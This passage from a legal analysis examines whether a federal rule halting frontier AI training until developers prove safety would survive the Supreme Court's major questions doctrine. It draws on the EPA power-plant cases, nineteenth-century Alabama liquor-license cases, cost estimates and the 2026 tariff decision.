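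Under that method, Kagan thought the Clean Power Plan was clearly lawful. Congress told the EPA to choose the "best system", and a scheme for trading emission credits is a system in the ordinary sense of the word. Elsewhere in the Clean Air Act, Congress used phrases such as "best available control technology" to confine the agency to technology installed at a plant, but it did not do so in section 111(d). In 1977 it had required a "technological" system for new plants but left that word out for existing ones. The majority called the text vague, and Kagan answered that it was broad rather than vague.

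Kagan's practical objection to the majority's approach is a strong one. The grid takes electricity from the cheapest plants first, so any rule that raises a coal plant's costs reduces its share of the market. A requirement to install equipment can do this as surely as a trading scheme can, and the type of rule doesn't determine the size of the effect. Carbon capture, for example, is equipment at the plant, so it belongs to the traditional type of regulation that the majority accepted. But the Trump administration had concluded that requiring it "would almost certainly force the closure" of the coal plants affected. Kagan wrote that any problem was "not with the channel, but with the volume". Judges who look at the type of rule rather than the size of its effect may strike down a moderate rule and uphold a drastic one.

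Kagan also accepted that agencies sometimes claim too much power. In her view, agencies lost the earlier cases because they had acted outside their expertise or because their interpretation conflicted with the rest of the statute. Her approach would give the general-safety version of the training standard a decent chance, since a new AI safety law would probably assign the work to an agency with relevant expertise. It would help the existing-statute version much less, since existing laws probably don't authorize the standard even on an ordinary reading.

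### Limits that a plant can meet on site

In 2024 the EPA issued almost exactly the rule Kagan had described, and opponents challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases against agency rules. From 2032, coal plants that planned to run into 2039 or later had to meet a limit based on capturing 90% of their carbon dioxide. Plants that would close before 2032 were exempt.

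West Virginia and two dozen other states sued, arguing that the EPA had set "impossible-to-meet standards" and that the new rule was "no less problematic" than the Clean Power Plan, according to the Climate Litigation Database. *Supreme Court allows EPA emissions rule to stand while litigation continues* (Howe, 2024) reports that industry groups warned that power companies would have to make "irreversible decisions about plant closures". West Virginia also argued that Congress had reserved for itself the decision about how much coal power there should be.

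An AI developer would similarly argue that the training rule is a "standard" in name only, because nobody could meet it and the industry would close. That argument failed against the EPA's rule, at least at first. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2024), a three-page order issued that July, a D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the rule. The judges saw no major question, because the EPA had "claimed only the power" to set limits based on measures that make a plant run more cleanly, which was "well within EPA's bailiwick". None of the three judges noted a dissent, although one of them, Neomi Rao, has long criticized broad delegations to agencies.

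To decide whether the doctrine applied, the panel looked at the kind of power the EPA was using. It did not say that the plants would stay open. It treated the claim that nobody could meet the limits as a separate, ordinary question of whether the agency had been arbitrary in finding carbon capture "adequately demonstrated", and it thought the challengers were unlikely to win on that record.

The order is useful to an agency, but it is weak authority because the D.C. Circuit was only predicting the result when it decided whether to suspend the rule while the case went on. The Supreme Court also declined to suspend the rule in October 2024, in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2024), though Justice Thomas would have done so. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that the challengers had a "strong likelihood of success" on at least some of their arguments, as The Washington Times (2024)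 reported, but he saw no need to suspend the rule yet because compliance work would not begin until June 2025. He may have had in mind the major questions doctrine, the evidence on carbon capture, or both.

The D.C. Circuit heard the full case in December 2024 but had not ruled when the administration changed. The EPA then proposed to repeal all of its greenhouse gas standards for power plants or, alternatively, only the most burdensome ones, including those for existing plants, according to Decarbonfuse's *EPA sends final rule to repeal power plant greenhouse gas standards*. Administrator Lee Zeldin signed a final partial repeal on September 14, 2026, according to the EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*. The courts may now never decide whether the 2024 limits raised a major question.

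Even if the order had been a final ruling, the training standard would differ from the carbon-capture rule in an important way. The EPA named a technology and found that it worked, while the agency behind the training standard could not name a method that makes a new model provably safe. An honest agency would have to admit this in its own record.

### The "de facto electric-vehicle mandate"

The question also arose, more subtly, with exhaust limits for carmakers. The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set emission standards for new motor vehicles. For greenhouse gases, the agency limited the average emissions of each manufacturer's fleet and counted electric cars as zero. As the limit fell, selling more electric cars became the obvious way to comply. In one EPA scenario for its 2024 standards, battery-electric cars made up more than half of new light vehicles by 2032.

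Texas, Kentucky and other challengers called this a de facto electric-vehicle mandate. They said the EPA was phasing out engines under a power to make them cleaner, and that this decision belonged to Congress. The agency relied on the wording of its rule, which let manufacturers meet the average with any mix of technologies and did not require anyone to build an electric car.

Both sides could cite *West Virginia*. The challengers could argue that the EPA was again shifting an industry from one kind of product to another. The EPA could argue that it had regulated car exhaust for half a century and that a carmaker, unlike a coal plant operator under the Clean Power Plan, could meet the limit with technology in its own vehicles.

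The D.C. Circuit heard this argument in September 2023, in a challenge to an earlier set of standards, and had not decided it when President Trump returned to office. When the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding on greenhouse gases in February 2026, it also repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, according to *Regulatory Reset*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The dispute has so far produced arguments for both sides but no answer. It would become live again if a court reversed the repeal or a later administration restored the standards.

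### A thousand-dollar liquor license

American courts dealt with disguised bans long before federal safety agencies existed. Gorsuch's concurrence in *Learning Resources* cited an 1857 Alabama case about the town of Cahaba, which charged $1,000 for a liquor license. The town fined James Burnett for selling without one and then jailed him. He asked the state's highest court to release him.

The town council had set a price for liquor licenses, and it seemed to have plenty of authority to do so. The town's charter let the council make any local laws it thought necessary for "health, peace, order, and good government", and expressly let it grant liquor licenses. Setting a price sounds like a normal part of granting a license.

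In *Ex parte Burnett*, the Supreme Court of Alabama held that Cahaba's town council had exceeded its powers. When the legislature granted the town's charter in 1819, state law charged $20 for a license to keep a tavern in a town, and that license covered liquor sales. The council set a price fifty times as high, which the court called "in its nature prohibitory". The court reasoned that the power to grant licenses included a power to withhold them, but not a power to prohibit the trade. A town could charge more than the state did, as long as the price did not amount to a prohibition.

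One retailer had paid the $1,000 and "driven a prosperous business", but the court said this made no difference. The ordinance could therefore count as a prohibition without stopping every sale. Likewise, an AI agency could not rely on saving its rule by approving one unusual developer.

The court also compared Cahaba with Marion, another Alabama town that had charged $1,000. It had treated Marion's fee as a prohibition too, but upheld it because the legislature had given Marion the power to prohibit liquor sales, a power Cahaba lacked.

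When Cahaba asked for a rehearing, the judges added that a town could not punish people for selling without a license until it provided "some legal mode by which a retailer may obtain a license". Otherwise it could ban the trade by refusing everyone. The Supreme Court of Alabama decided *Ex parte Mayor of Anniston* (1890) on the same principle. Mrs. Untreiner had no way to get a license, so the court treated the city's ordinance as a prohibition, which the city had no power to make. Three years later, in *Ex parte Sikes*, the same court wrote that authority to "license and regulate" a business does not include authority to prohibit it absolutely. It also said that the legislature could have expressly let the city of Troy ban liquor sales or charge $2,000 for a license.

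The Anniston case closely matches the training standard, since both involve a required license that nobody can get. But these cases are much weaker evidence about federal law than the resemblance suggests. Federal judges don't have to follow them. No other justice joined Gorsuch's concurrence, and he cited *Burnett* to show that courts have long demanded clear authority for extraordinary powers, not as a test for recognizing a hidden ban. Nineteenth-century judges were also unusually suspicious of towns. Under the rule in a leading treatise that Gorsuch quoted, courts resolved any reasonable doubt about a town's power against the town. Federal courts do not read every safety statute that way, and the Cahaba liquor trade was not a matter of vast national significance.

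In his concurrence, Gorsuch, one member of the current Court, says that Cahaba's fee "effectively" banned the sale of liquor and that the town needed an express power to do that. An agency could answer that the town council set the fee and could have lowered it at any time, while no regulator chooses what computer scientists can prove. But the agency chose the word "proved" and decided to refuse every application that leaves substantial doubt.

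### Applying the tests to the training standard

The wording test helps the agency somewhat. Paragraph (a) forbids training only "until" the developer has proved safety, and paragraph (b) defines what the developer must prove, as a licensing rule normally would. But the text opens with "No person shall begin a training run", so the wording itself forbids training by default. The Clean Power Plan lost in the Supreme Court even though its wording was milder.

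The effect test favors the developer because, on present evidence, every application would fail and frontier training in the United States would stop. Effect alone does not explain the decided cases, however. The Clean Power Plan raised a major question even though it had no measurable effect. The carbon-capture limits threatened to close coal plants, but the only court to address the point saw no major question.

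The power test fits both results, which is a good reason to prefer it. In 2022 the EPA claimed a power to choose the country's mix of energy sources, and in 2024 it claimed a power to make each plant run more cleanly. The test also fits the Alabama cases, where the court used the likely effect of a fee to work out which power a town was exercising, then checked whether the legislature had granted it. Under this test, predicted effects matter mainly as evidence of which power is being claimed.

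The weakness of looking at the power a rule claims is that lawyers can describe almost any power as large or small. The agency would say it claims a power to set safety standards, while the developer would say the agency claims a power to decide whether the United States builds more capable AI. Kagan was partly objecting to this freedom when she complained about channel and volume, and the majority never fully answered her.

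The cases suggest that a judge can choose between the descriptions by checking whether a company could comply by doing the same thing better, though no court has stated this as a rule. A coal plant could meet the carbon-capture limits that way, if the EPA was right about the technology. But Roberts stressed that under the Clean Power Plan there was "no control a coal plant operator can deploy" to reach the limits, so the operator had to produce less or subsidize its competitors. The training standard is more severe, because the agency will refuse a developer even if it tests more carefully, guards its computers better and hires more safety researchers. The developer can comply only by not training, and there are no credits for it to buy.

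The agency could reasonably reply that safety research is a way of doing the same thing better. A strict standard gives companies a reason to invent what they lack, and developers might learn to prove safety sooner if they could not train until they did. Congress took this approach in 1970, when it required carmakers to cut several pollutants by about 90% within a few years, before they had the technology to do it. But Congress chose that target itself. A statute that tells an agency to force new technology would be strong evidence that the agency has the power it claims, but a statute about defense supplies or consumer products would not.

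The agency might also argue that it is making one technical finding, on whether the proof is good enough, and not balancing national interests as the EPA was. It could add that experts should make that finding, which would carry some weight with judges who share Kagan's concern for expertise. But the agency already balanced those interests when it made "substantial doubt" a reason for refusal, because it decided that the country should give up the benefits of new frontier models for as long as the doubt lasts. Roberts thought Congress would keep a tradeoff of that size for itself.

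The halt also differs from the incidental effects described in the *West Virginia* footnote. A scrubber cleans a plant's emissions while the plant runs, and any loss of customers adds nothing to that benefit. The training standard's immediate benefit comes entirely from refusing to let training runs go ahead.

An agency could stay closer to the carbon-capture order by requiring particular security measures, specified tests during training, and a pause when a test reveals a dangerous ability. Some developers might find these requirements too expensive and drop out, but the agency would be regulating how companies train models, and a company that complied could continue. The rule's cost might still raise a major question, but the agency could truthfully say it was claiming less than the power to halt the industry.

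In both the existing-statute version and the general-safety version, the training standard as written relies on the agency's claim that it may decide on its own to stop frontier training. A court following *West Virginia* would very probably call that claim major. The power is just as large in the express-halt version, so careful wording of the rule would not make the question smaller there either. But in that version Congress would have granted the power in plain words, as Alabama's legislature did for Marion but not for Cahaba.

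## How large the halt would be, and whether splitting it up helps

The kind of power an agency claims probably matters most, but judges who apply the major questions doctrine nearly always cite figures too, such as the money at stake and the number of people a rule affects. They also mention how fiercely the public has argued about it. A developer would want to show that a halt to frontier training is enormous, while the agency would look for ways to make it smaller, or at least look smaller.

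### What courts have counted

No statute or decision fixes the size at which a question becomes major. The figures in the leading cases range from millions of workers to trillions of dollars:

| Case | Government action | Figure in the case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Ban on evictions | Nearly $50 billion | Blocked |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | Vaccine mandate for large employers | 84 million workers | Blocked |
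| *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) | Vaccine mandate for health facilities | 10 million workers | Allowed |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | Clean Power Plan | "Billions" in compliance costs | Struck down |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Cancellation of student loans | $430 billion | Struck down |
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | Emergency tariffs | $4 trillion and $15 trillion | Struck down |

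Chief Justice Roberts collected most of these figures in the Supreme Court's tariff decision. In the part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, he wrote that the stakes "dwarf those of other major questions cases".

The figures measure different things. The $430 billion was debt that the government would have canceled. The $50 billion was rental aid that Congress had approved separately, which the Court used as a rough guide to the eviction ban's economic impact. The tariff figures were the government's own forecasts of the benefits of its tariffs, which it said would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion and lead to trade agreements worth $15 trillion.

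The tariff case is a warning to an AI agency, which could justify a halt only by describing a very large danger, perhaps to everyone in the country. The larger the danger it described, the more easily a developer could argue that Congress would have wanted to make the decision itself.

*Biden v. Missouri* is good evidence that covering a large number of people is not enough to trigger the major questions doctrine. The vaccine mandate in that case covered about 10 million workers at facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money, and only the dissenters saw a question of vast significance. The majority thought the health department had long attached similar conditions to its funding.

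*Economic Significance in the Major Questions Doctrine* (Lam, 2024) compares the court cases with the fixed cut-offs that Congress and the White House use for other purposes. In 1981 President Reagan used an annual cost of $100 million to help define a "major rule", and Congress used the same figure in the Congressional Review Act of 1996. President Biden raised the White House's cut-off for a "significant regulatory action" to $200 million in 2023. These cut-offs help determine how much analysis and reporting a rule needs. They do not bind judges, and they are far too low to identify the extraordinary cases the doctrine is meant for. The eviction ban's $50 billion was about 500 times Reagan's figure.

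Lam thinks courts should look at each rule's economic context instead of adopting a fixed number. Justice Kavanaugh wrote the closest thing to a checklist in 2017, when he was still an appeals judge. He listed the money involved, the overall effect on the economy, the number of people affected, and the attention Congress and the public had paid to the issue.

### A rough estimate for the training standard

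The direct cost of complying with the training standard could be close to zero, because a developer that knows the agency will refuse its application has little reason to spend money preparing one. The agency would probably stress this and add that developers could keep selling every model they had already trained, so existing chatbots would keep working.

Developers would answer by pointing to the chips and data centers they had paid for to train new models. The cost of leaving these idle depends on how companies divide their computing, which they have rarely disclosed. That is starting to change. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its own. For a rough calculation, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses 66% of its computing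 to make models more capable, and 20% once it has agreed to slow down.

If frontier developers spend $100 billion a year on computing and 66% of it goes to new capabilities, that is $66 billion, which is more than the figure in the eviction case. A halt that cut the share to 20% would displace $46 billion of that work. For the displaced work alone to reach $50 billion, developers would have to spend about $109 billion a year on computing. As a group they very probably do, since several of the largest American technology companies each planned more than $100 billion in capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI data centers.

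This overstates the loss, because a developer could use the idle chips to serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, the company that slows down uses 51% of its computing that way. The loss is the difference between what the chips would have earned by training a new model and what they earn in their next best use. It could be small while demand for existing models is strong, but it would be much larger for a developer that had built a data center specifically for one giant run.

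The largest cost of a halt is probably the models that developers never get to train, and it is certainly the hardest to measure. Suppose, for simplicity, that frontier developers together earn $100 billion a year and that a new generation of models would raise this by half. A year without new models would then cost them $50 billion in revenue. Some of that growth would have come anyway as more customers adopted the old models. But the figure also omits the value customers would have gained beyond the price they paid, and any business lost to foreign developers. A careful judge would not add this loss to the cost of the idle chips, because the chips were valuable mainly for the models they would have produced.

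Even after large downward adjustments to the estimate, a halt lasting more than a year would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. That is closer to the scale of the eviction ban than to that of the tariffs, but the eviction ban was large enough to trigger the major questions doctrine.

The agency probably wouldn't gain much by pointing out that its rule applies to only a few companies, while the vaccine mandate applied to 84 million workers. A few companies dominated the tobacco industry in 2000, and the Supreme Court still refused to let the FDA regulate what it called "a significant portion of the American economy".

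### Where the agency sets the threshold

This estimate assumes a threshold low enough to catch the next frontier models. A halt at 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, would now miss many new models. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic has clarified that its count of operations includes the later stages of training. According to a reply to the post, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may still have used more than 10^26.

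With a threshold of 10^26, the training standard would have let most of Anthropic's 2026 models go ahead. The agency could truthfully tell a court that it had left much of the industry alone, but it would also have failed to stop many of the models it was worried about. If it lowered the threshold to catch them, the economic cost would rise towards the estimate above.

The agency could also base the threshold on pretraining loss instead of computation. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set themselves limits based partly on this measure. Such a limit would cover an efficient run that needed little computing, so the halt would be harder to avoid and more expensive. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning,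 the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Developers would lose less if the rule let them keep improving their existing models that way.

A high threshold might not protect the agency in court. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the EPA wanted to regulate greenhouse gases only from sources that released at least 100,000 tons a year. But the Clean Air Act set the thresholds at 100 to 250 tons, and the Supreme Court reasoned that the EPA's reading of the act would also cover millions of small sources, such as offices, schools and churches. The Court treated the question as major even though the EPA did not plan to regulate most of those sources.

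A developer would argue that an agency that can set the threshold at 10^27 this year can set it at 10^24 next year. The comparison isn't perfect, because the lower numbers were already in the Clean Air Act and the EPA acknowledged the consequences of its reading. But it suggests the agency would be better off if Congress wrote the threshold into the statute, where the agency could not lower it.

### Political significance

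Some major questions involve little money. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Attorney General tried to stop doctors from prescribing drugs for assisted suicide. The Supreme Court would not find that power in "oblique" statutory language, and it noted the "earnest and profound debate across the country" on the subject. Lam asks whether economic or political significance alone would be enough to make a question major, and the Court has not clearly answered.

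A halt to AI training would have plenty of political significance. Senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic are publicly discussing whether and how to slow frontier AI development, and members of Congress have been proposing AI regulators for years. Brookings' *The Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) discusses a 158-page bill from Senators Graham and Warren to create a digital regulator and a similar proposal from Senators Bennet and Welch. The Senate's 2026 drafts on unsafe models went further.

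In *West Virginia*, the Court found it significant that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact programs like the EPA's. Failed bills are weak evidence of what an older statute means, since a bill can fail for many reasons, including legislators' belief that the agency already has the power. They are better evidence that a subject is important and unsettled, which is all the developer needs to show at this stage. Rejected proposals could hurt the general-safety version most if senators had proposed an explicit halt and then removed it to win votes.

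### Four ways to make the rule look smaller

An agency that expects to lose in court because its rule is too large can change the rule's form. Hemel (2025), in *Major Questions Avoidance and Anti-Avoidance*, calls this "major questions avoidance" and divides the tactics into slicing, lumping, glossing and bypassing.

Slicing means issuing several small rules under one statute instead of one large rule. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sliced its eviction ban into periods of one to four months, and the Supreme Court struck the policy down only after the fifth version. An AI agency could order a six-month pause and keep renewing it. It could also slice by subject, starting with models for biology and then adding models for coding. But slicing by subject works badly for frontier AI, because one training run produces a model that covers many subjects. Slicing by time is more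 promising, since a six-month pause costs less than an open-ended halt.

Lumping means using several statutes to reach one goal. After the Supreme Court blocked the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt, the Biden administration turned to other laws. Eleven months later it announced that it had canceled $167 billion for 4.75 million borrowers, although courts blocked some of its further plans. For AI, the federal government could combine export licenses for foreign researchers, reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, and Federal Trade Commission orders against misleading safety claims. It probably has each of these powers, and together they could make frontier training slower and more expensive, but they would not let it refuse a training run.

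Glossing changes only how an agency describes its rule. In August 2021 the CDC's director called a new version of the eviction ban "tailored", though it applied to places where about 90% of Americans lived. An AI agency could call its rule "Technical Criteria for Pre-Training Evaluation" and say nothing about the future of the industry, but that would be hard to keep up once training had stopped. A court could also find the rule arbitrary because the agency hadn't addressed its main consequence. And presidents like to take credit for large policies. President Biden, for example, told an audience in Wisconsin that the Supreme Court had blocked his debt plan, but "that didn't stop us".

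Bypassing means avoiding rulemaking. The agency could publish guidance saying that it considers training without proof of safety an unfair practice, then sue the first developer that tried it. Guidance does not formally bind anyone, but companies often follow it to avoid being sued. Judges may also recognize this as a way around rulemaking. In 2022 the federal health department issued guidance that hospitals must perform abortions in some emergencies, and argued that Texas could not challenge the guidance because it only interpreted an existing law. Two federal courts disagreed, finding that it set a new policy with legal consequences.

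Splitting the halt into smaller rules would require a separate rulemaking for each one. The EPA issued 384 rules in 2023 and could probably manage a few more, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued three, and a new AI agency's capacity would probably be closer to the commission's at first. Splitting the halt also invites the objection that the agency has treated similar companies differently. If it paused coding models and let biology models continue, it would need a good reason.

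### Whether judges would add the pieces together

Taxpayers often split one transaction into several steps to pay less tax, and courts can respond by taxing the transaction as a whole. Hemel considers whether courts could similarly treat an agency's separate actions as one, and thinks it would be difficult.

A court could step in at the beginning if a developer challenging the first six-month pause asked the judge to consider every renewal that might follow. Hemel objects that the judge would have to imagine rules that do not exist yet, and that the developer would be taking a risk by arguing that the agency's reading of the statute supports much broader rules. If the judge agreed but did not think that even the broader rules raised a major question, the agency would end up with more power than it had asked for. A company that trains many kinds of models has good reason to worry about this.

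These difficulties are smaller for the training standard than for most rules. If the agency refuses a coding model because nobody can prove that a new model is safe, it has the same reason to refuse every other model above the threshold, and a judge could easily foresee that all such training would stop. The agency could avoid the problem by promising to end the pause after six months even if nobody had proved a model safe, but it would then be claiming a smaller power and giving up the rule it wanted.

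A court could instead wait for the later rules and judge their combined effect. Hemel thinks this is more likely, but by then the early rules may have changed the industry in ways that a court cannot undo. An AI agency might accept losing in court after its rules had already had that effect. The CDC issued its first eviction ban in September 2020 and its last in August 2021, and some people who think safety research needs more time would gladly accept a similar year of paused training, even if the agency then lost in court. Developers would try to prevent this by asking a court to suspend the first pause during the case, as the Supreme Court did with the Clean Power Plan.

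### Refusing one license at a time

The agency might also refuse applications one at a time, much as the FDA has done with e-cigarettes. Each refusal would affect one company and one training run, and the agency would argue that a decision that small cannot raise a major question.

Legal scholars Todd Phillips and Beau Baumann gave this argument some support in 2024. They would confine the major questions doctrine to rulemaking. They consider an enforcement case "less major" because the agency proceeds case by case under existing precedent and leaves a court to interpret the statute. That reasoning fits lawsuits better than licensing, because an agency that refuses a license interprets the statute itself, and a court becomes involved only if the applicant sues.

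Capozzi (2026), in *Agency Enforcement Proceedings and the Major Questions Doctrine*, argues that the doctrine applies to enforcement and to individual decisions as well. Agencies can change the law in this way just as they can with rules, often with less notice to the public. If the doctrine did not apply, they would have an incentive to stop writing rules and make policy through individual cases. Capozzi, who is also Missouri's solicitor general, relies on several precedents:

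- In an 1897 case, the Interstate Commerce Commission asked a court to enforce the rates it had set for particular railroads. The Supreme Court asked whether the commission had the power to set railroad rates at all, and stressed the billions of dollars invested in the industry.
- In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the State Department refused a passport to a suspected Communist after a hearing. The Court read the department's broad power over passports narrowly.
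- In *Tesla v. NLRB* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board had ruled on one carmaker's uniform policy. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, objected that the board's reasoning would make all company uniforms presumptively unlawful.

*Kent* is the closest case to a refused license, but it is weaker support than it looks because the Court relied on the freedom to travel, which a training run does not involve. Baumann also denies that the 1897 case belongs to the major questions doctrine. Lower court rulings do not all support Capozzi, either. In 2023 a federal judge in Idaho declined to apply the doctrine to a Federal Trade Commission lawsuit because the agency was only asking a court to apply a statute.

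A 2024 decision in New York is more encouraging for an AI agency because it rested on the size of the industry involved. The Securities and Exchange Commission had sued Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected the company's major questions defense, writing that the cryptocurrency industry "cannot compare" with the industries in the Supreme Court's cases. Yet digital currencies were worth about $1 trillion in 2022, and about one in five Americans had invested in them, according to Capozzi, who thinks the question was plainly major. If Failla was right, not every dispute over regulating a very valuable industry is a major question. But the commission was trying to apply securities law to an industry, while an AI agency would be stopping one from making its next product.

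Capozzi's strongest point is that the Supreme Court considers the whole power an agency claims, even when the action before it is small. That fits the reasoning in *West Virginia* and would probably be decisive in a case about AI licenses. A refusal based on the applicant's own failings, such as poor security or a failed test, would raise no major question. If the agency refused because no developer can prove safety, the first applicant could point out that this reason covers the whole industry.

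No existing statute requires a license for AI training, so an agency relying on existing law would also have to create the requirement by rule, and a developer could challenge that rule before anyone had applied for a license. Refusing individual applications becomes a more serious option if Congress creates the license itself. Courts generally review such refusals deferentially, so the agency would have an advantage in disputes about whether an applicant's evidence was good enough.

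### The government as a customer

To avoid relying on regulation, Brookings proposed that federal, state and local governments buy AI services only from companies that kept the voluntary safety commitments the White House negotiated in 2023. Large public and private buyers would also set up an agency to rate AI products. The two former telecommunications officials who made the proposal thought the Supreme Court would find it difficult to interfere with the government's purchasing power.

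A government that wanted to stop frontier training could adapt the idea by refusing to buy from any developer that began a large run without first proving the model safe. A developer that earned a tenth of its revenue from governments would probably give up those sales rather than fall behind its competitors, while one that depended on military contracts might stop training. The condition would halt frontier training only if public contracts were worth more to each developer than its next model, which seems unlikely for the largest companies.

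Purchasing conditions are also less safe in court than Brookings suggested. In *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022), the Fifth Circuit used the major questions doctrine to block an order that President Biden had based on a procurement statute and that required federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated. The Ninth Circuit upheld the same order in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), partly because it thought the doctrine did not apply to the President, but it later vacated that decision as moot. Three Supreme Court justices have since applied the doctrine to a President's tariffs.

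Much would depend on how closely the condition related to what the government was buying. A government-run hospital system can surely require tests of the model that will advise its doctors. If it also requires the developer not to train any other large model for anyone, it is using the contract to regulate the rest of the company's business, and a judge could reasonably ask where Congress authorized that.

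## How clear the authorization must be, and how the justices divide

Once a judge decides that halting frontier training is a major power, the agency has to show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court has repeatedly stated this requirement, but the justices disagree about what makes a statute clear. They argued about it at length in *Learning Resources*, the tariff case of February 2026, which produced seven opinions.

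### What the tariff case decided

The case depended on the meaning of two words in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in a declared emergency. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used the act to impose tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10% on goods from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Several small businesses and 12 states sued.

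On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorize tariffs. All six justices in the majority (Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson) joined a part of the opinion that gives ordinary textual reasons. The act lists nine verbs, including "regulate", and the other eight have nothing to do with raising revenue. The government could not name another federal statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. When Congress lets a President set tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and imposes strict limits. The act's power to "regulate" also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made the act partly unconstitutional.

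Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine, so the holding concerns the meaning of "regulate". In that part, Roberts wrote that the President needed clear authorization because he was claiming a vast power that no earlier President had found in the act in about half a century. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented, and no account of how the doctrine works won more than three votes.

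### Three statutes with general words

The precedents closest to an AI safety law come from the pandemic, when agencies relied on general language to take very large actions.

In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the workplace vaccine case, the Court distinguished workplace dangers from dangers people face everywhere. It accepted that OSHA could protect researchers who work with the COVID-19 virus, but stressed that the agency had never issued a broad public health rule of this kind. An AI agency under the general-safety version would have a better argument than OSHA did, because the dangers of a new model come from the activity Congress told the agency to make safe. But *NFIB* doesn't settle whether the power to make an activity safe includes the power to stop it.

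*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the student loan case, depended on how to read the Secretary of Education's power to "waive or modify" the rules of student aid programs in a national emergency. Six justices thought that "modify" suggests modest changes and that the Secretary had in effect written a new program. Even if the words could cover such a program, they said, he would have needed clear authorization. Kagan, in dissent, read the same words as a deliberately broad grant, meant for emergencies that Congress could not foresee. Following the majority's reasoning, a developer could argue that a law giving an agency power to "issue standards" for AI training suggests that training will continue under those standards.

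The agency's best precedent is *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), which the Court decided the same day as *NFIB*. The statute behind the vaccine mandate for health facilities gave only a general power to set health and safety conditions and did not mention vaccines. Roberts and Kavanaugh joined the three liberal justices in finding it sufficient, partly because the health department had imposed similar conditions before. A new AI agency would have no such history.

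### Gorsuch's agents and Barrett's babysitter

Gorsuch takes the strictest view. He treats Congress as a principal and executive officials as its agents, and he argues that courts have long required agents to point to clear language granting any extraordinary power. His examples include the Alabama liquor case and a 1786 English case. In the English case, a company of knife makers had broad authority to regulate its members but could not seize their poorly made forks, because Parliament had not expressly authorized it to impose forfeitures.

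Gorsuch also has a practical reason for strictness. If a court wrongly reads a doubtful statute in the President's favor, Congress can recover the power only by passing a law that the President will want to veto. If the court errs the other way, Congress can grant the power in clearer words. An AI agency might reply that the second error could also be permanent, since a catastrophe could happen while Congress was still debating. Gorsuch would probably not be persuaded. He accepts that legislating is slow and that a pressing problem makes it tempting to bypass Congress, but he thinks the process was designed to be slow.

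He denies requiring magic words. He wrote that the emergency powers act would have been clear enough if it had mentioned a "tax on imported goods" or "monetary exactions on foreign imports". By the same reasoning, an AI law would not need the word "halt", but it would need a phrase that specifically describes stopping training, which "ensure that advanced AI is safe" does not do.

Barrett joined Roberts's whole opinion but disagrees with Gorsuch about why the doctrine exists. She thinks it is part of reading words in context, and that the context includes the Constitution. Because the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself. In *Nebraska* she illustrated this with a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. If the babysitter takes them on an overnight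 trip to an amusement park, she has probably exceeded what the parent authorized, even though the children had fun.

Gorsuch thinks the babysitter example supports him. He argues that the trip seems excessive only because the babysitter is an agent, and that the other parent could take the children on the same trip with the same instruction. Barrett answers that she never claimed common sense alone could explain the cases. She objects that a judge who passes over the most natural reading of a statute to keep big decisions with Congress is making policy. If the Constitution lets Congress give a power to the executive, she asks, "who are we to get in the way?" According to an analysis in Lawfare, the extra demand for clarity effectively forces Congress to say "We really mean it."

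The disagreement could decide a case about the general-safety version, because Barrett accepts "less obvious" clues, while Gorsuch wants precise words. In her example, the parent might have shown the babysitter where the suitcases were, or mentioned a budget of $2,000 for weekend entertainment. An AI law could contain similar clues, such as a fund to compensate developers whose data centers stood idle, or a requirement that the agency tell Congress each year whether it should keep refusing all applications. Neither provision would make much sense unless Congress had expected long refusals. Barrett might well find that sufficient, but Gorsuch probably would not.

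### Kagan's ordinary reading

Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, saw no need for the doctrine in the tariff case. She examines a statute's words, their place in the wider scheme, and what common sense suggests about how Congress usually delegates. The emergency powers act pairs nine verbs with 11 kinds of transaction, and Kagan observed that none of the 99 resulting actions, apart from the one in dispute, involves raising revenue. She also thought the government's reading would let any President escape the limits in the ordinary tariff laws by declaring an emergency.

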